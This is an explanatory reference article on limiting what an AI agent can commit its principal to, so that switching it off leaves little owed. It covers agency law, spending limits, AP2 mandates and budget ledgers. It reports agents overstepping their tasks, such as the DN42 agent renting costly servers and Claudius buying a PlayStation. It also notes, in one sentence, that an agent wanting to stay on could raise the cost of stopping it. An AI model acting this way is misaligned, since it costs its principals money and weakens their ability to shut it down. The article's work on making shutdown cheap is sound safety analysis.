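# Limiting what an AI agent can commit to, so that little is owed when it is cut off

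## What can an AI agent still owe after it is switched off?

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal with little human involvement by taking actions such as browsing websites, filling in forms and giving instructions to other software. People and companies now let agents buy goods, rent computers, book travel and hire workers. Most of these acts involve a promise to an outside party that the person or organisation behind the agent has to keep. Switching the agent off prevents further promises but does not cancel earlier ones. Keeping the outstanding promises small enough that nobody hesitates to switch the agent off is partly a problem of AI safety and partly one of ordinary contract law.

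A purchase from May 2026 shows the difficulty. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) describes how an operator gave an agent full access to an account at Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing power, and asked it to index DN42, a hobbyist network whose members practise running internet infrastructure. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), the agent rented five large servers with 48 virtual processors each, along with load balancers and other services. It then ran its set-up template repeatedly, which duplicated all of this. By community estimates, a $5-a-month server would have been enough.

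The operator shut the agent down after 24 hours, but AWS still charged the operator's card $6,531.30. The agent had mentioned that its AWS key would expire the following week, but the key's expiry would not have reduced the bill either. AWS later made a concession and agreed to accept $1,894.

### Who owes what to whom

The terms "agent" and "principal" come from the law of agency, which deals with people who act for other people. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes the standard American definition, in which an agent acts "on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control". That definition covers only people and legal entities such as companies. Software is neither, so an AI agent is an agent only in the everyday sense, and a seller has to seek payment from someone else.

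That someone is the principal, the person or organisation that the agent acts for and that bears its obligations. In the DN42 case, this was the operator. The counterparty is the third party the agent deals with, here AWS.

An agent's authority is what its principal has permitted it to do. A credential is what technically lets the agent act, such as a password, a card number or an access key. What a credential allows can differ greatly from what the principal permitted. For example, the DN42 operator wanted a scan of a hobby network but handed over a key that could rent almost anything AWS sells.

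Revocation withdraws the agent's authority so that it can make no new commitments. Principals usually do this by disabling the agent's credentials. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes ending an agent's active session from the more thorough "de-provisioning", which permanently removes its identity and all its permissions, because an agent that has lost only its session may keep registrations and trust relationships that someone could later misuse. Even de-provisioning only removes the agent's access, so a supplier with a signed order still holds that order afterwards.

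The supplier holds an open commitment, which is a promise to pay or perform that the agent has made and that nobody has yet fulfilled, cancelled or transferred. Open commitments are easy to overlook because an agent can finish its task and leave some behind. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a constructed example of two travel agents that produce the same itinerary at the same price. Anyone who checked only the itinerary would rate the two equally, even though one of them marked the trip complete while an old booking hold was still unresolved.

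### Five kinds of remainder

**Completed payments** leave nothing owing, because the money has already gone. The Wall Street Journal tested an Anthropic shopkeeping agent named Claudius, which lost more than $1,000 within three weeks. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish*, it bought the PlayStation for "marketing purposes". Switching Claudius off does not recover the money. A shop may take back a PlayStation, but a live fish would be harder to return.

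Banks are unlikely to help recover a payment the agent made. According to Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, under the US rules for electronic transfers from consumer accounts, a consumer who gave an agent credentials is presumed to have authorised the transfer, even if the agent went beyond what the consumer intended. Credit cards offer somewhat more protection, since a cardholder can dispute charges for goods that they did not accept or that were not delivered as agreed.

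An action is **in flight** when the agent has sent a request and nobody yet knows the outcome. For example, an agent submits a hotel booking, the principal revokes its authority three seconds later, and the hotel's confirmation arrives ten seconds after that. Mondaq treats payments as the user's responsibility until the bank is notified of a revocation, but a booking request may be in a system that no such notice reaches. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes the general pattern, in which an agent reads an approval, prepares a request and commits it later. If the principal withdrew the approval in between, the service can still apply the change and report success. At the moment of cut-off, the principal cannot tell whether they owe the full price of the room or nothing.

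**Contracts still to be performed.** An agent may order forty office chairs for delivery in six weeks, or engage a translator for three months. If the principal revokes the agent's authority before the chairs are delivered or paid for, the supplier is still entitled to deliver them and receive payment. These contracts are the most obvious open commitments, and often the largest, because an agent can sign a year-long contract as quickly as it can make a small purchase.

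**Recurring charges**, unlike a single order, keep growing after the cut-off. A rented server costs money every hour until somebody turns it off, even if the agent that rented it no longer exists, and a subscription likewise continues until somebody cancels it. The US consumer finance regulator, the CFPB, warns in *You have protections when it comes to automatic debit payments* that cancelling an automatic payment does not cancel the contract behind it, and gives gym and cable subscriptions as examples. It adds in *What is autopay?* that a borrower who stops the automatic payments on a loan must make them by another method. Blocking an agent's card similarly stops the payments without cancelling the debt.

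**Claims for breach.** Suppose the principal refuses the chairs and ignores the supplier. The supplier then has a claim for compensation, which can differ greatly from the contract price. In one of the examples in the Indian Contract Act of 1872 (available on India Code), a buyer agrees to take 50 maunds of rice and then refuses delivery. The buyer owes the amount by which the contract price exceeds what the seller can now get for the rice. If the contract price was 1,000 rupees and the rice sells for 900 elsewhere, the claim is 100 rupees. If it sells for 1,000 or more, there is no shortfall in price.

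Breaking a contract is therefore sometimes much cheaper than performing it, at least for a buyer of goods that other people want. It saves nothing on a debt already due, because the Act gives the creditor the full sum plus interest. An agent that sells can end up owing money when it expected to receive it. In another of the Act's cases, a supplier promises 1,000 tons of iron at 80 rupees a ton, knowing that the buyer has a contract to resell it at 100, and fails to deliver. The supplier has to pay 20,000 rupees for the buyer's lost profit.

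### Revocation works forward only

All five remainders survive for the same reason, which Wang and colleagues state as a rule for testing agents (R3). Revoking an agent's authority prevents any new use of it from the moment the revocation takes effect, but does not cancel purchases or promises that a counterparty has already accepted. The rule also covers remote actions whose result is still uncertain.

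Wang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing the principal's agreement with the agent, which sets what the agent may do, from the principal's agreement with the counterparty, which sets what those two owe each other. Revocation ends the first agreement, but obligations under the second remain until the parties deal with them. By their account, the parties can amend, discharge, transfer, remedy, dispute or keep an obligation.

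The rule is much older than software. Section 204 of the same Indian Act, set out in LawX's *Section 204 of The Indian Contract Act, 1872*, bars a principal from revoking authority for obligations that arise from acts the agent has already done. In its illustration, an agent buys 1,000 bales of cotton for his principal in his own name, which makes him personally liable for the price. The principal cannot then revoke his authority to pay for the cotton. This protects a human agent from having to pay with his own money. An AI agent has no money of its own, so any claim for the price is directly between the seller and the principal.

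A principal can on its own revoke an agent's authority, at any time and without giving a reason, but it usually needs the counterparty's consent to get out of a commitment, unless the contract already provides an exit. Under the Act, a creditor may accept 2,000 rupees in full settlement of 5,000, but does not have to. AWS settled for about 29 percent of the DN42 bill, but a principal cannot count on a creditor to do this. A debtor also needs the creditor's agreement to transfer the debt to somebody else.

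Even after a principal revokes an agent's authority, a counterparty who has not heard of the revocation may be able to hold the principal to a new deal under the doctrine of apparent authority, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes.

### Why the cost of stopping is a safety problem

Researchers call an AI system corrigible if it is open to correction and shutdown. Most work on corrigibility concerns how the system behaves. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes the problem as designing agents that show appropriate shutdown behaviour. It explains that the problem came up because people who worry about dangerous AI are often told that someone could just turn it off, and they reply that this may be harder than it looks.

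An AI agent that halts as soon as its principal asks can still be expensive to halt. Kolt notes that a principal can end a human agent's role by revoking their authority, but terminating an AI agent in a high-stakes setting may be costly or impractical because of the economic losses that follow. Kolt lists this problem separately from the possibility that an agent resists shutdown.

The more it costs to stop an agent, the stronger an operator's suspicion must be before stopping it makes financial sense. Suppose the operator thinks there is a probability *p* that the agent is malfunctioning. Letting a malfunctioning agent run on would lose *L*, and stopping it costs *K* whether or not anything was wrong. An operator who cares only about expected money stops the agent when *p* × *L* is greater than *K*. If *L* is $10,000 and *K* is $100, the operator stops the agent once *p* exceeds 1 percent.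 If *K* is $4,000, the operator waits until *p* exceeds 40 percent, and the agent may have done a lot of damage by then. The operator waits even longer if part of *L* falls on other people and the operator ignores that part.

*K* contains only what stopping the agent makes worse. If the principal must pay for the forty chairs whether or not the agent keeps running, their price is no reason to keep it running and does not belong in *K*. Cancellation fees, breach claims over work the agent was about to do, and the staff time needed to find out what is open all belong, as does the lost value of things that are useless without the agent. The translator costs the same for three months either way, but with the agent off nobody is sending any texts to translate. (An agent that preferred to stay on would have its own reason to increase *K*, which is a separate worry.) Real operators may also find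 it harder to disregard money already committed than this reasoning assumes, since somebody often has to report the loss on the day of the shutdown.

There is little evidence on how often the cost of stopping a bad system keeps it running. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) used two language models to code reports of AI harm and found no stop in roughly 80 percent of 1,213 incidents. Where a stop was possible but absent, the paper looked at whether legal authority or technical capacity was missing, and for agentic systems it was mostly technical capacity. Those categories cannot show whether anyone held off because of what they would owe. The figures do suggest that operators of agents often lack a working way to stop them, which limiting the agents' commitments would not fix.

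The EU's AI Act requires that high-risk systems be able to halt "in a safe state", and Perez complains that such provisions rarely specify what counts as one. For a purchasing agent, the phrase should have a financial meaning. It is hard to call an agent's state safe if it halts with two hundred unconfirmed orders outstanding.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) raises the same concern at the scale of whole institutions. An organisation may keep the legal right and the physical means to stop a system but find it increasingly hard to do so because it has no workable alternative. The paper's remedies are independent fallback systems, staff who still know how to do the work, and rehearsed transitions. Prepared in advance, all three reduce the disruption that stopping the system would cause. Limits on an agent's commitments reduce the part of that disruption that comes from unkept promises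 to outsiders.

### Five measures and two tests

Principals have five main ways to limit what is owed when an agent is switched off. Spending limits cap what the agent may pay or promise. Escrow places money with a third party or a program, which releases or refunds it on agreed conditions. Expiry and cancellation clauses let a commitment lapse on a set date or end on notice. A countersignature requirement means that a commitment takes effect only once a human approves it. A record of open commitments gives the principal a list to work from when the agent stops.

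Each measure should be judged on how little is still owed when the agent is cut off, and on how easily the principal can unwind what remains. Unwinding means ending, reversing or transferring a commitment after the agent has made it, or compensating the counterparty for it. A large commitment can be easier to unwind than a small one. A $5,000 hotel booking with free cancellation until Friday can be cancelled on Thursday at no cost, while there may be no way to get out of a $200 non-refundable train ticket, even for a fee.

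## How do you calculate what a cut-off would leave owing?

Before switching an agent off, a principal would want to know the most it could still owe outsiders afterwards. Three things can add to that amount: contracts the agent has already signed, contracts it manages to sign before the revocation takes effect, and actions it has sent without hearing back. Adding up the worst case for each gives an upper bound:

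**Most the principal can owe = exit costs of open commitments + (highest signing rate × revocation delay × largest single commitment) + maximum charges of actions with unknown outcomes**

This formula is specific to this reference, but it combines standard parts from accounting, computer security and payment systems. Its result differs from the stopping cost *K*, which leaves out anything the principal would have to pay even if the agent kept running.

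The example from here on is a purchasing agent that signs one service contract a day. Each contract costs $100 a month for 12 months of 30 days, so each one commits the principal to $1,200. After 360 days, an old contract ends each time a new one begins, so 360 contracts stay live and the principal pays $36,000 a month.

Some of those contracts have almost run out and others have barely started. On average half the term remains, so the principal still owes about 360 × $600, or $216,000. The general rule is monthly payments × term in months ÷ 2. (Billing dates shift the result somewhat. It is $198,000 if suppliers bill at the start of each month and $234,000 if they bill at the end.)

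### Exit cost and full remaining value

The $216,000 is what the principal would still pay if it let all the contracts run to the end. The exit cost is the least it must pay to end them today, which can be far lower. Accountants draw the same distinction for loss-making contracts. The IFRS Foundation's *Costs considered in assessing whether a contract is onerous* quotes the international standard IAS 37, which measures the unavoidable cost of a contract by the "least net cost of exiting", the lower of the cost of fulfilling the contract and the compensation and penalties for failing to fulfil it.

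If the principal could end each of the 360 contracts on one month's notice, leaving them all would cost at most $36,000. KPMG (2022) notes that companies can cancel many contracts, such as routine purchase orders, without a penalty before delivery.

An upper bound on what would be owed should count only exits that the principal can take without anyone else's agreement. Refusing delivery and paying compensation may cost less than the contract price, as with the rice in the Indian Contract Act, but that depends on a resale price nobody knows beforehand. For a buyer, the contract's full remaining value is the safer figure unless the contract gives a right to cancel at a stated cost. For an agent that sells, that figure can be too low, because delivering what the agent promised can cost more than the customer is paying.

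Someone also has to do the cancelling. A server rented by the hour costs almost nothing to cancel, but its charges continue until a person turns it off. Because they have no set end date, there is no full remaining value to calculate.

Bank regulators treat this risk more cautiously than accountants do. According to KPMG, a company makes no provision for a contract it can end without penalty. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, generally has them count 40 percent of the credit they have promised but customers have not yet drawn as exposure, and 10 percent even when they can cancel at any time without notice. It also tells national supervisors to consider a higher percentage where something may limit a bank's ability to cancel in practice.

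These percentages help determine how much capital a bank must hold. A customer may draw the whole credit line, so the percentages are not worst cases. But the regulators' caution is appropriate for a principal that has just shut down the only system that could identify which contracts to cancel.

### Contracts signed during the delay

Revocation takes time to reach every system that accepts the agent's credential, and the agent may keep signing in the meantime. Suppose the purchasing software accepts up to 20 contracts an hour and revocation takes 15 minutes. The agent could then sign five more contracts, adding $6,000 to what the principal owes. (This assumes that the principal is bound by them, which is a question of apparent authority.)

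The rate in the formula has to be the fastest at which the agent could sign contracts, because unusual behavior may be the reason the principal is revoking its authority. Even at a usual pace of one contract a day, the principal should round up to a whole contract. The formula gives about a hundredth of a contract in 15 minutes, or $12.50, but the agent can only sign whole contracts, so the principal should count one, or $1,200.

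The calculation should also use the largest contract the credential allows, rather than the largest the agent has signed. If the agent has only signed $1,200 contracts but its credential would also work for a $50,000 one, the five extra contracts could cost $250,000. If nothing limits the size of a contract, the amount owed has no upper bound.

*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) considers agents' requests to software in general. It derives the number of requests an agent can make after its access is revoked by multiplying its request rate by the delay before it is cut off, and compares ways of cutting it off. In one simulation, an agent made 100 requests per time step. When its credential was left to expire after 60 steps, it made 6,000 requests after the revocation. Sending the revocation out directly, with a network delay of five steps, reduced this to 500.

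A credential that had to be renewed after 50 requests allowed only 50 after the cut-off. Parakhin proves that this kind of limit holds however fast the agent is. But it applies to each permission separately, so an agent with several permissions can exceed it in total. For the purchasing agent, a credential good for five signatures would cap the extra commitments at $6,000, whatever the delay.

Where the delay does matter, the principal has to measure it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) proposes a system that limits how much elevated authority an agent can hold over time. It acknowledges that the agent can exceed this limit by up to the most authority it holds during the revocation delay, and that a working prototype would have to measure that delay.

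### Actions whose outcome nobody knows

An action still in progress at the cut-off may turn out to leave its full price owing, or nothing. Until the principal finds out which, the bound has to include the full price.

*TrustBound* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) separates several claims that people often confuse when a business pauses its agent before a payment has been confirmed. One is that the agent can start no new payments. Another is that "exposure is covered", meaning the business has reserved enough money for every payment that could still go through. A stronger claim is that no further payment can happen, and the strongest adds that the business knows which payments did happen. To calculate an upper bound on what it owes, the business needs only covered exposure, so it can do this within minutes of the cut-off, before anyone has traced the missing replies.

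The amount to count for each action is the amount reserved before it was sent. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) keeps the maximum charge for each action reserved until a complete receipt shows the actual charge. It also counts payments with identical details separately, which matters when an agent repeats itself, as the DN42 agent did when it kept running its set-up template.

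Releasing the money reserved for a purchase when the seller's deadline passes without an answer is unsafe. *From Conversations to Commitments* (Eberhardt and Habiba, 2026) shows why, using a hypothetical airline that books hotel rooms for stranded passengers. A hotel may have confirmed before the deadline, but the airline may not have received the confirmation yet. If the airline releases the money and books elsewhere, it may owe both hotels. The paper's design therefore keeps the money reserved until the airline has verified that the hotel closed the offer. When Eberhardt and Habiba removed this rule from a small formal model, the model reached states in which a confirmed booking had no money reserved for it.

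Suppose the purchasing agent has two unanswered orders, each for a $1,200 contract, which add $2,400 to the bound. If none of the existing contracts allows early exit, the bound is $216,000 + $6,000 + $2,400 = $224,400. If all of them allow exit on one month's notice, it falls to $44,400. That figure still includes the seven possible new contracts at full price, because a malfunctioning agent may not have insisted on a notice clause.

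### Why a daily limit does not fix the total

Nearly all of the $224,400 comes from contracts signed in the ordinary course of business. A flow limit restricts how much the agent may spend or commit in a period, but the purchasing agent would comply with a limit of $1,200 a day and still leave $216,000 owing. This holds whether the limit applies to the value of the contracts it signs each day or to its average daily payments over the month.

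This follows from Little's law, which states that the average number of items in a system equals their arrival rate multiplied by the average time each one stays. Wolff (2011), in *Little's Law and Related Results*, illustrates it with a friend's wine cellar. The cellar holds about 3,000 bottles and the friend drinks about 300 a year, so a bottle stays for ten years on average. For the purchasing agent, one new contract a day, each live for 360 days, means 360 live contracts at a time.

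The law also works when the items are dollars. The agent promises $1,200 a day, and the principal pays each contract off evenly over 360 days, so the average dollar stays owed for 180 days. Multiplying $1,200 a day by 180 days gives $216,000 again. Wolff also gives an extension of the law that reaches the same result from the area under a graph. Plotted against time, the debt on one contract is a triangle that starts at $1,200 and reaches zero after 360 days. Its area is 216,000 dollar-days, and multiplying that by one contract a day gives $216,000.

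Little (2011), in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, says that once the arrival rate is fixed, the only way to reduce the amount in a system is to shorten the time it stays there. For contracts paid in even instalments, that means a shorter term. In every row below, the agent signs $1,200 of new promises a day, has 360 live contracts and costs $36,000 a month.

| Contract term | Contracts signed | Still owed |
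|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 12 a day | $18,000 |
| 3 months | 4 a day | $54,000 |
| 12 months | 1 a day | $216,000 |
| 24 months | 1 every 2 days | $432,000 |

Someone watching only the monthly payments could not tell these agents apart. The payments also lag behind the amount owed as it builds up. Halfway through the first year, the agent with 12-month contracts costs $18,000 a month, half of its eventual level, but the principal already owes $162,000, three quarters of the eventual total.

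Little's law gives an average, so an agent that signs in bursts can leave much more than that owing if it is cut off at a bad moment. A principal who estimates an agent's debts from its expected signing rate can also underestimate that rate. Wolff's own cellar turned out too small for this reason. Wolff planned for 200 bottles a year, each kept for five years, which called for space for 1,000 and some spare room, but bottles arrived faster than expected.

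A stock limit avoids the estimate by capping the total owed at any one moment. Eberhardt and Habiba require that, for every new offer, existing commitments, reservations and the most the offer could cost must not together exceed the budget. In their example, an airline has a budget of 200,000 dirhams. It reserves 72,000 for one hotel and 58,000 for another, which leaves 70,000, so it can accept a third offer of 52,000. The design has not been built in full.

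With a stock limit of $50,000, the purchasing agent would have to stop signing contracts after about six weeks, when the principal had paid only a few thousand dollars. After that, payments on existing contracts would make room for a new 12-month contract about every eight days at first, and about every four days on average in the long run. The agent could also switch to shorter contracts and sign more of them.

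If the same check also covers contracts signed during the revocation delay, the total cannot exceed $50,000, however long the delay lasts. A rogue agent could still use up whatever was left under the limit. Real spending controls may apply such a check, or they may look only at payments.

Counting the maximum can restrict an agent more than necessary. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) deducts a conservative amount from an agent's budget for each action and does not immediately return the difference when the actual loss is smaller. According to the paper, the agent can therefore run out of authority sooner than its losses would justify. A principal using a strict stock limit will likewise sometimes turn down purchases it could have afforded.

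### What the bound leaves out

The bound adds up money, so it misses promises that have no price, such as agreeing to keep a supplier's data confidential or to buy from nobody else for a year. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) suggest keeping separate accounts for money, data loss, availability and legal exposure where these cannot be converted into a common unit. Under Eberhardt and Habiba's stricter rule, software stops the agent from accepting any offer whose maximum cost the software cannot calculate. That keeps open-ended charges out of the total, but a promise of exclusivity could still pass the check if the software put its cost at zero.

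The calculation also misses commitments made through a route nobody counted, such as a second card or an old supplier account. Nandi and colleagues show that you cannot detect such a payment from records of the known route, because those records look the same whether or not it was made.

Correlated claims are harder to deal with. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated 50 purchasing agents belonging to one company, each allowed orders of up to $50,000. The company would tolerate $250,000 in total unrecoverable losses. A supplier's price alert made buying attractive to all the agents at once. Every order stayed within its own agent's limits, yet unrecoverable losses averaged 2.4 times what the company would tolerate. The bound therefore has to cover all of a principal's agents together, using the rate at which they sign when they all act simultaneously.

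A shared budget kept the simulated losses within the limit as long as the estimates behind it were right. It counted each purchase at 52 percent of its value, on the assumption that the company would usually recover about three quarters. When the same shock cut average recovery to one quarter, losses exceeded the limit in 59 percent of runs, while the budget still appeared sound. Estimates of exit costs can fail in the same way if they depend on resale or a supplier's goodwill. For example, a supplier who would waive the cancellation fee on one contract may not do so for forty.

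Counting every purchase at full value would prevent this, because the company cannot lose more on a purchase than it paid, but it would also mean doing less business. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler found that, in a mix of refundable and final purchases, a budget based on correctly estimated losses let through 1.8 times as much value as one based on full prices.

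## Do spending limits cap what is owed or only what is paid?

Most spending limits cap what an agent pays. They also cap what its principal owes if the agent pays in full at purchase, as when it buys a book by card. But each of the purchasing agent's contracts commits the principal to $1,200, while only $100 leaves the principal's account in the first month.

Principals can choose from four common kinds of limit. A per-transaction limit caps each payment. A period limit caps total spending over a fixed period, such as a calendar month, or a rolling window, such as the last 24 hours. A lifetime budget caps the agent's total spending on a task. A prefunded balance is money the principal puts into a separate account or wallet, so that the agent can spend only what is there. The table covers the case where the supplier bills monthly and the limit applies only to payments.

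| Limit | What it counts | Who enforces it | Does splitting a purchase get round it? | A 12-month contract at $100 a month registers as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per transaction | Each payment separately | Card issuer, wallet or payment software | Yes | $100 |
| Period | Payments within the period | The same, if it keeps a total | Only across periods | $100 in each month |
| Lifetime budget | All payments so far | Whoever keeps the running total | No | $100 at first, $1,200 after a year |
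| Prefunded balance | Money left in the account | The account provider | No | $100 at first, $1,200 after a year |

Any of these limits would count $1,200 at once if the supplier charged for the whole year in advance, but nothing when the agent signed if the first month were free.

### One contract under four limits

A per-transaction limit is the easiest to enforce, because the card issuer or wallet needs no record of earlier payments. It is also the easiest to get round. A $500 limit blocks a single payment of $1,200 but allows three orders of $400, or twelve instalments of $100. (If the principal also uses the limit as the threshold for human approval, splitting the purchase avoids that too.)

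An agent cannot get around a period limit by splitting a purchase into smaller payments within the period, but it can by spreading the payments over several periods. Suppose the principal sets a limit of $36,000 a month, which is what the purchasing agent normally pays once it has 360 contracts. A malfunctioning agent could sign all 360 on its first day. The first instalments would total exactly $36,000, so the limit would allow them, and the principal would owe another $396,000. Lowering the limit the next day would not cancel that debt.

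The payments company Dakota also counts payments that an agent has scheduled but not yet made. It counts each one in the period when it falls due, so twelve monthly instalments of $100 would use $100 of each month's limit. This prevents the agent from promising the same month's money twice. But the agent could still commit the full limit for every month of a year, and a contract whose payments it never scheduled would not count toward the limit.

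Dakota's limits also used to reset by accident. Changing a limit meant cancelling it and creating a new one, which started counting from zero. If an agent had spent 9,000 of a monthly limit of 10,000 and the principal raised the limit to 20,000, the agent could spend another 20,000. Under Dakota's current system, it could spend another 11,000.

A lifetime budget never resets, but an agent can still commit to more than the budget by agreeing to pay in instalments. With a $1,200 budget, it could sign twelve one-year contracts at $100 a month and pay the first month of each. The principal would then owe another $13,200, and the agent would have no money left to pay it.

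Lifetime budgets work better for metered services, where the debt grows only as the agent uses the service. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a research system in which two of four agents got stuck asking each other for clarification. Nobody noticed for eleven days, and the bill came to $47,000. A budget that counted usage as it happened could have stopped the agents early.

Ye and Tan propose giving each agent a "contract" with a budget for every resource it uses, such as 100,000 tokens (the units of text that AI companies bill for) or $5 of outside spending. The agent must stop when any budget or its time runs out, or when somebody cancels the contract. But this contract is between the principal and the agent, so ending it frees the agent's unused budget without changing what a supplier is owed.

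The account provider enforces a prefunded balance whatever the agent does. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) gives the example of ATXP, a payment provider that returns the web's "payment required" code once an agent's wallet is empty. But if a contract has eleven instalments left when the wallet runs out, the principal still owes them. Prefunding caps obligations only if the agent buys solely from sellers who demand full payment in advance. The principal can then lose the balance but will not owe those sellers anything more for what the agent bought.

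### AP2 and the running total

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a set of rules for proving to shops and payment companies that a user authorised an agent's purchase. Google announced it in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for login standards. Version 0.2, set out in *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, relies on signed documents called mandates.

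A closed mandate authorises one specific purchase. An open mandate authorises a purchase that meets certain constraints, so the agent can buy something while the user is away. Each kind pairs a checkout mandate, which covers the goods, with a payment mandate, which covers the money.

Suppose a user wants to buy two concert tickets for at most $1,000 as soon as they go on sale. The user approves a pair of open mandates on a screen run by ordinary software rather than by an AI model. The mandates include the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them. When the tickets appear, the merchant signs an offer and the agent signs closed mandates for it. The user's credential provider, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment mandate against the user's constraints and issues a payment token. The merchant checks the checkout mandate and completes the sale.

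AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists the constraints a user can set. An amount range caps a single payment. A recurrence constraint lets the agent reuse a payment mandate, for example once a month for at most 12 payments, and a budget constraint caps the total of those payments. Other constraints restrict the merchants, items, payment methods and dates.

A user could therefore authorise a 12-month service at $100 a month and see in advance that it would cost up to $1,200. But the budget counts each instalment only when the agent pays it. After the first month, a $1,200 budget has $1,100 left, which the agent can spend on something else unless other constraints prevent it.

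The payment mandate has no field for the length of a contract either. The merchant's offer may state the length, but the two constraints AP2 defines for checkouts cover only merchants and items. Developers can add others, such as a cap on the total price over a contract's term. Anyone checking a mandate must treat an unrecognised constraint as failed, so a merchant whose software did not support the new cap could not ignore it.

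AP2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows, and those in its examples last an hour. Once a mandate has expired, the agent can no longer use it to buy anything, but a 12-month contract signed within that hour still runs for its full term.

An agent could also try to use one open mandate to buy the tickets from each of several merchants. AP2 forbids this. After presenting an open mandate, the agent must not present another until it has a receipt showing that the first was rejected.

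This rule binds the shopping agent. Credential providers, card networks and payment processors "MAY" reject overlapping mandates but do not have to. Yet AP2 also assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection (hidden instructions in text that an agent reads), and tells developers to treat every language model as a potential attacker.

AP2's solution is to separate the agent's language model from the rest of its software. Ordinary code can check each closed mandate before signing it, and the model must not be able to alter the receipts. This should work if the developer builds it properly, but a merchant can't tell from the mandate whether the developer did.

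The budget constraint raises a similar problem. AP2 requires a running total of earlier payments but does not specify who keeps it. The credential provider is the obvious candidate, since it has to check the constraints on every payment. But a mandate can allow several payment methods, and if these belong to different providers, each provider may see only the payments made through it. Two providers could then let through $2,000 on a $1,000 budget, unless the agent's software or someone else combined their totals.

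*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) proposes the Agent Identity Protocol, which by design leaves the running total of spending to others. An AIP token identifies an agent and states what it may do and how much it may spend. An agent that delegates work can lower the budget on the token it passes on but cannot raise it. In one example, the budget falls from $5 to 50 cents and then to 10 cents as the work passes down a chain of agents.

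Each of these figures is a ceiling for one token, and it doesn't go down as the agent spends. Whoever checks a token doesn't add up earlier spending. Prakash leaves that to the system that runs the agents. An agent with a $5 ceiling could give twenty sub-agents a token with a $5 ceiling each, and all twenty tokens would be valid. Prakash's software rejected all 600 attacks in a test, but none of the six types of attack involved overspending across several tokens.

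### How a budget for two payments can yield three

To prevent this kind of multiplication, Ye and Tan require that the budgets an agent gives its sub-agents add up to no more than its own. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, by Zhu and Wang, shows that agents can follow this rule and still overspend. In its example, a coordinator is allowed to make two payments and assigns one each to workers A and B.

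1. B makes its payment.
2. A sends its payment request, but the reply gets lost.
3. The coordinator's software stops waiting, assumes that A has failed and returns A's payment to the budget.
4. B receives the returned payment and spends it.
5. A's original request goes through after all.

The agents have now made three payments. If each were for a $1,200 contract, the principal would have bought $3,600 worth of contracts on a $2,400 budget.

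Step 3 makes the same mistake that could leave Eberhardt and Habiba's airline owing two hotels. However long the wait, it is impossible to be sure whether a request was lost or its reply is late.

Zhu and Wang prevent this by accounting for every part of the budget at all times:

**Issued = available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + spent + forfeited**

Money in transit is moving from one agent to another, and neither can spend it. Reserved money is for a payment that an agent has prepared but not sent. Once the agent may have sent the payment, the money becomes quarantined until somebody establishes the outcome. Forfeited money is quarantined money that the principal has given up on recovering, because nobody can find out what happened. (The paper's word for "spent" is "committed".)

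After step 2 of the example, one of the two budgeted payments is spent and the other is quarantined. None is available, so B cannot pay again, however long the coordinator waits. When A's payment goes through, the quarantined payment becomes spent and the total is still two.

Each reservation covers the most a payment could cost, and if the receipt is for less, the difference is released. The full amount becomes available again only if the seller's system certifies that it never accepted the request and will reject it if it arrives late. Without that certification, the money stays reserved, so the principal may lose part of the budget to payments that never happened.

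A ledger can balance and still omit some payments. Zhu and Wang therefore add a second condition, that every actual payment must match exactly one reservation. They prove that the two conditions together keep total charges within the budget, even when payments with unknown outcomes are counted at their maximum.

The proof rests on nine assumptions, some of which would be hard for ordinary sellers to meet. The seller's payment system must recognise a repeated request as a repeat, never charge more than the reserved maximum and issue truthful receipts. The agent must have no other way to pay. If a seller issues receipts but might process a repeated request twice, the method still prevents unsafe refunds but no longer guarantees the total. If the only evidence is the agent's own report, the ledger will add up but may not match what the principal owes.

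Zhu and Wang tested the method on small models, using two programs that explored possible sequences of events. They also ran it as two processes sharing a database and crashed them at various points. The budget held in all these tests, and the checks caught a deliberately faulty version that refunded payments after a timeout. They did not try it with real AI models or in a working business.

Agents that lose contact with each other cannot safely share the last of a budget, because each could spend it without the others knowing. The principal has to divide the money beforehand. Five agents sharing $50,000 would get $10,000 each, and one might have to stop buying while another had most of its share left.

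### Debiting the parent's budget

Wang (2026) describes AESP, a protocol for agents that pay with cryptocurrency, which enforces shared budgets from a single place. A sub-agent's limits come out of what remains of its parent's budget, and everything the sub-agent spends also counts against the parent. The software checks the budget and reserves the money in a single step, so two agents cannot both claim the last $1,200.

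AESP also applies its limits to contracts. Before signing a contract for an agent, the software checks the price as though the agent were about to pay it. The purchasing agent's contract would count as $1,200 if the price field held the full year's total. But the standard form has no field for instalments or for the length of the contract, so if the price field held $100 and the item description read "per month", the contract would probably count as $100.

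AESP's limits cover the last 24 hours, the last seven days and the calendar month, so even a contract counted at its full price soon stops counting against them. A contract signed in March uses up part of March's limit and none of April's, although most of the instalments are still to come. This is still a flow limit, which caps the commitments made in each period rather than the total owed, so the purchasing agent could stay within $36,000 a month and go on owing $216,000.

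AESP also keeps a separate limit for each currency and does not convert between them, so an agent with limits of 10,000 in each of two currencies pegged to the dollar can spend $20,000. Wang has designed a test with 1,500 simulated requests but gives no results from it. The guarantees depend on the agent having no way to reach the signing software except through these checks.

### Overspending in practice

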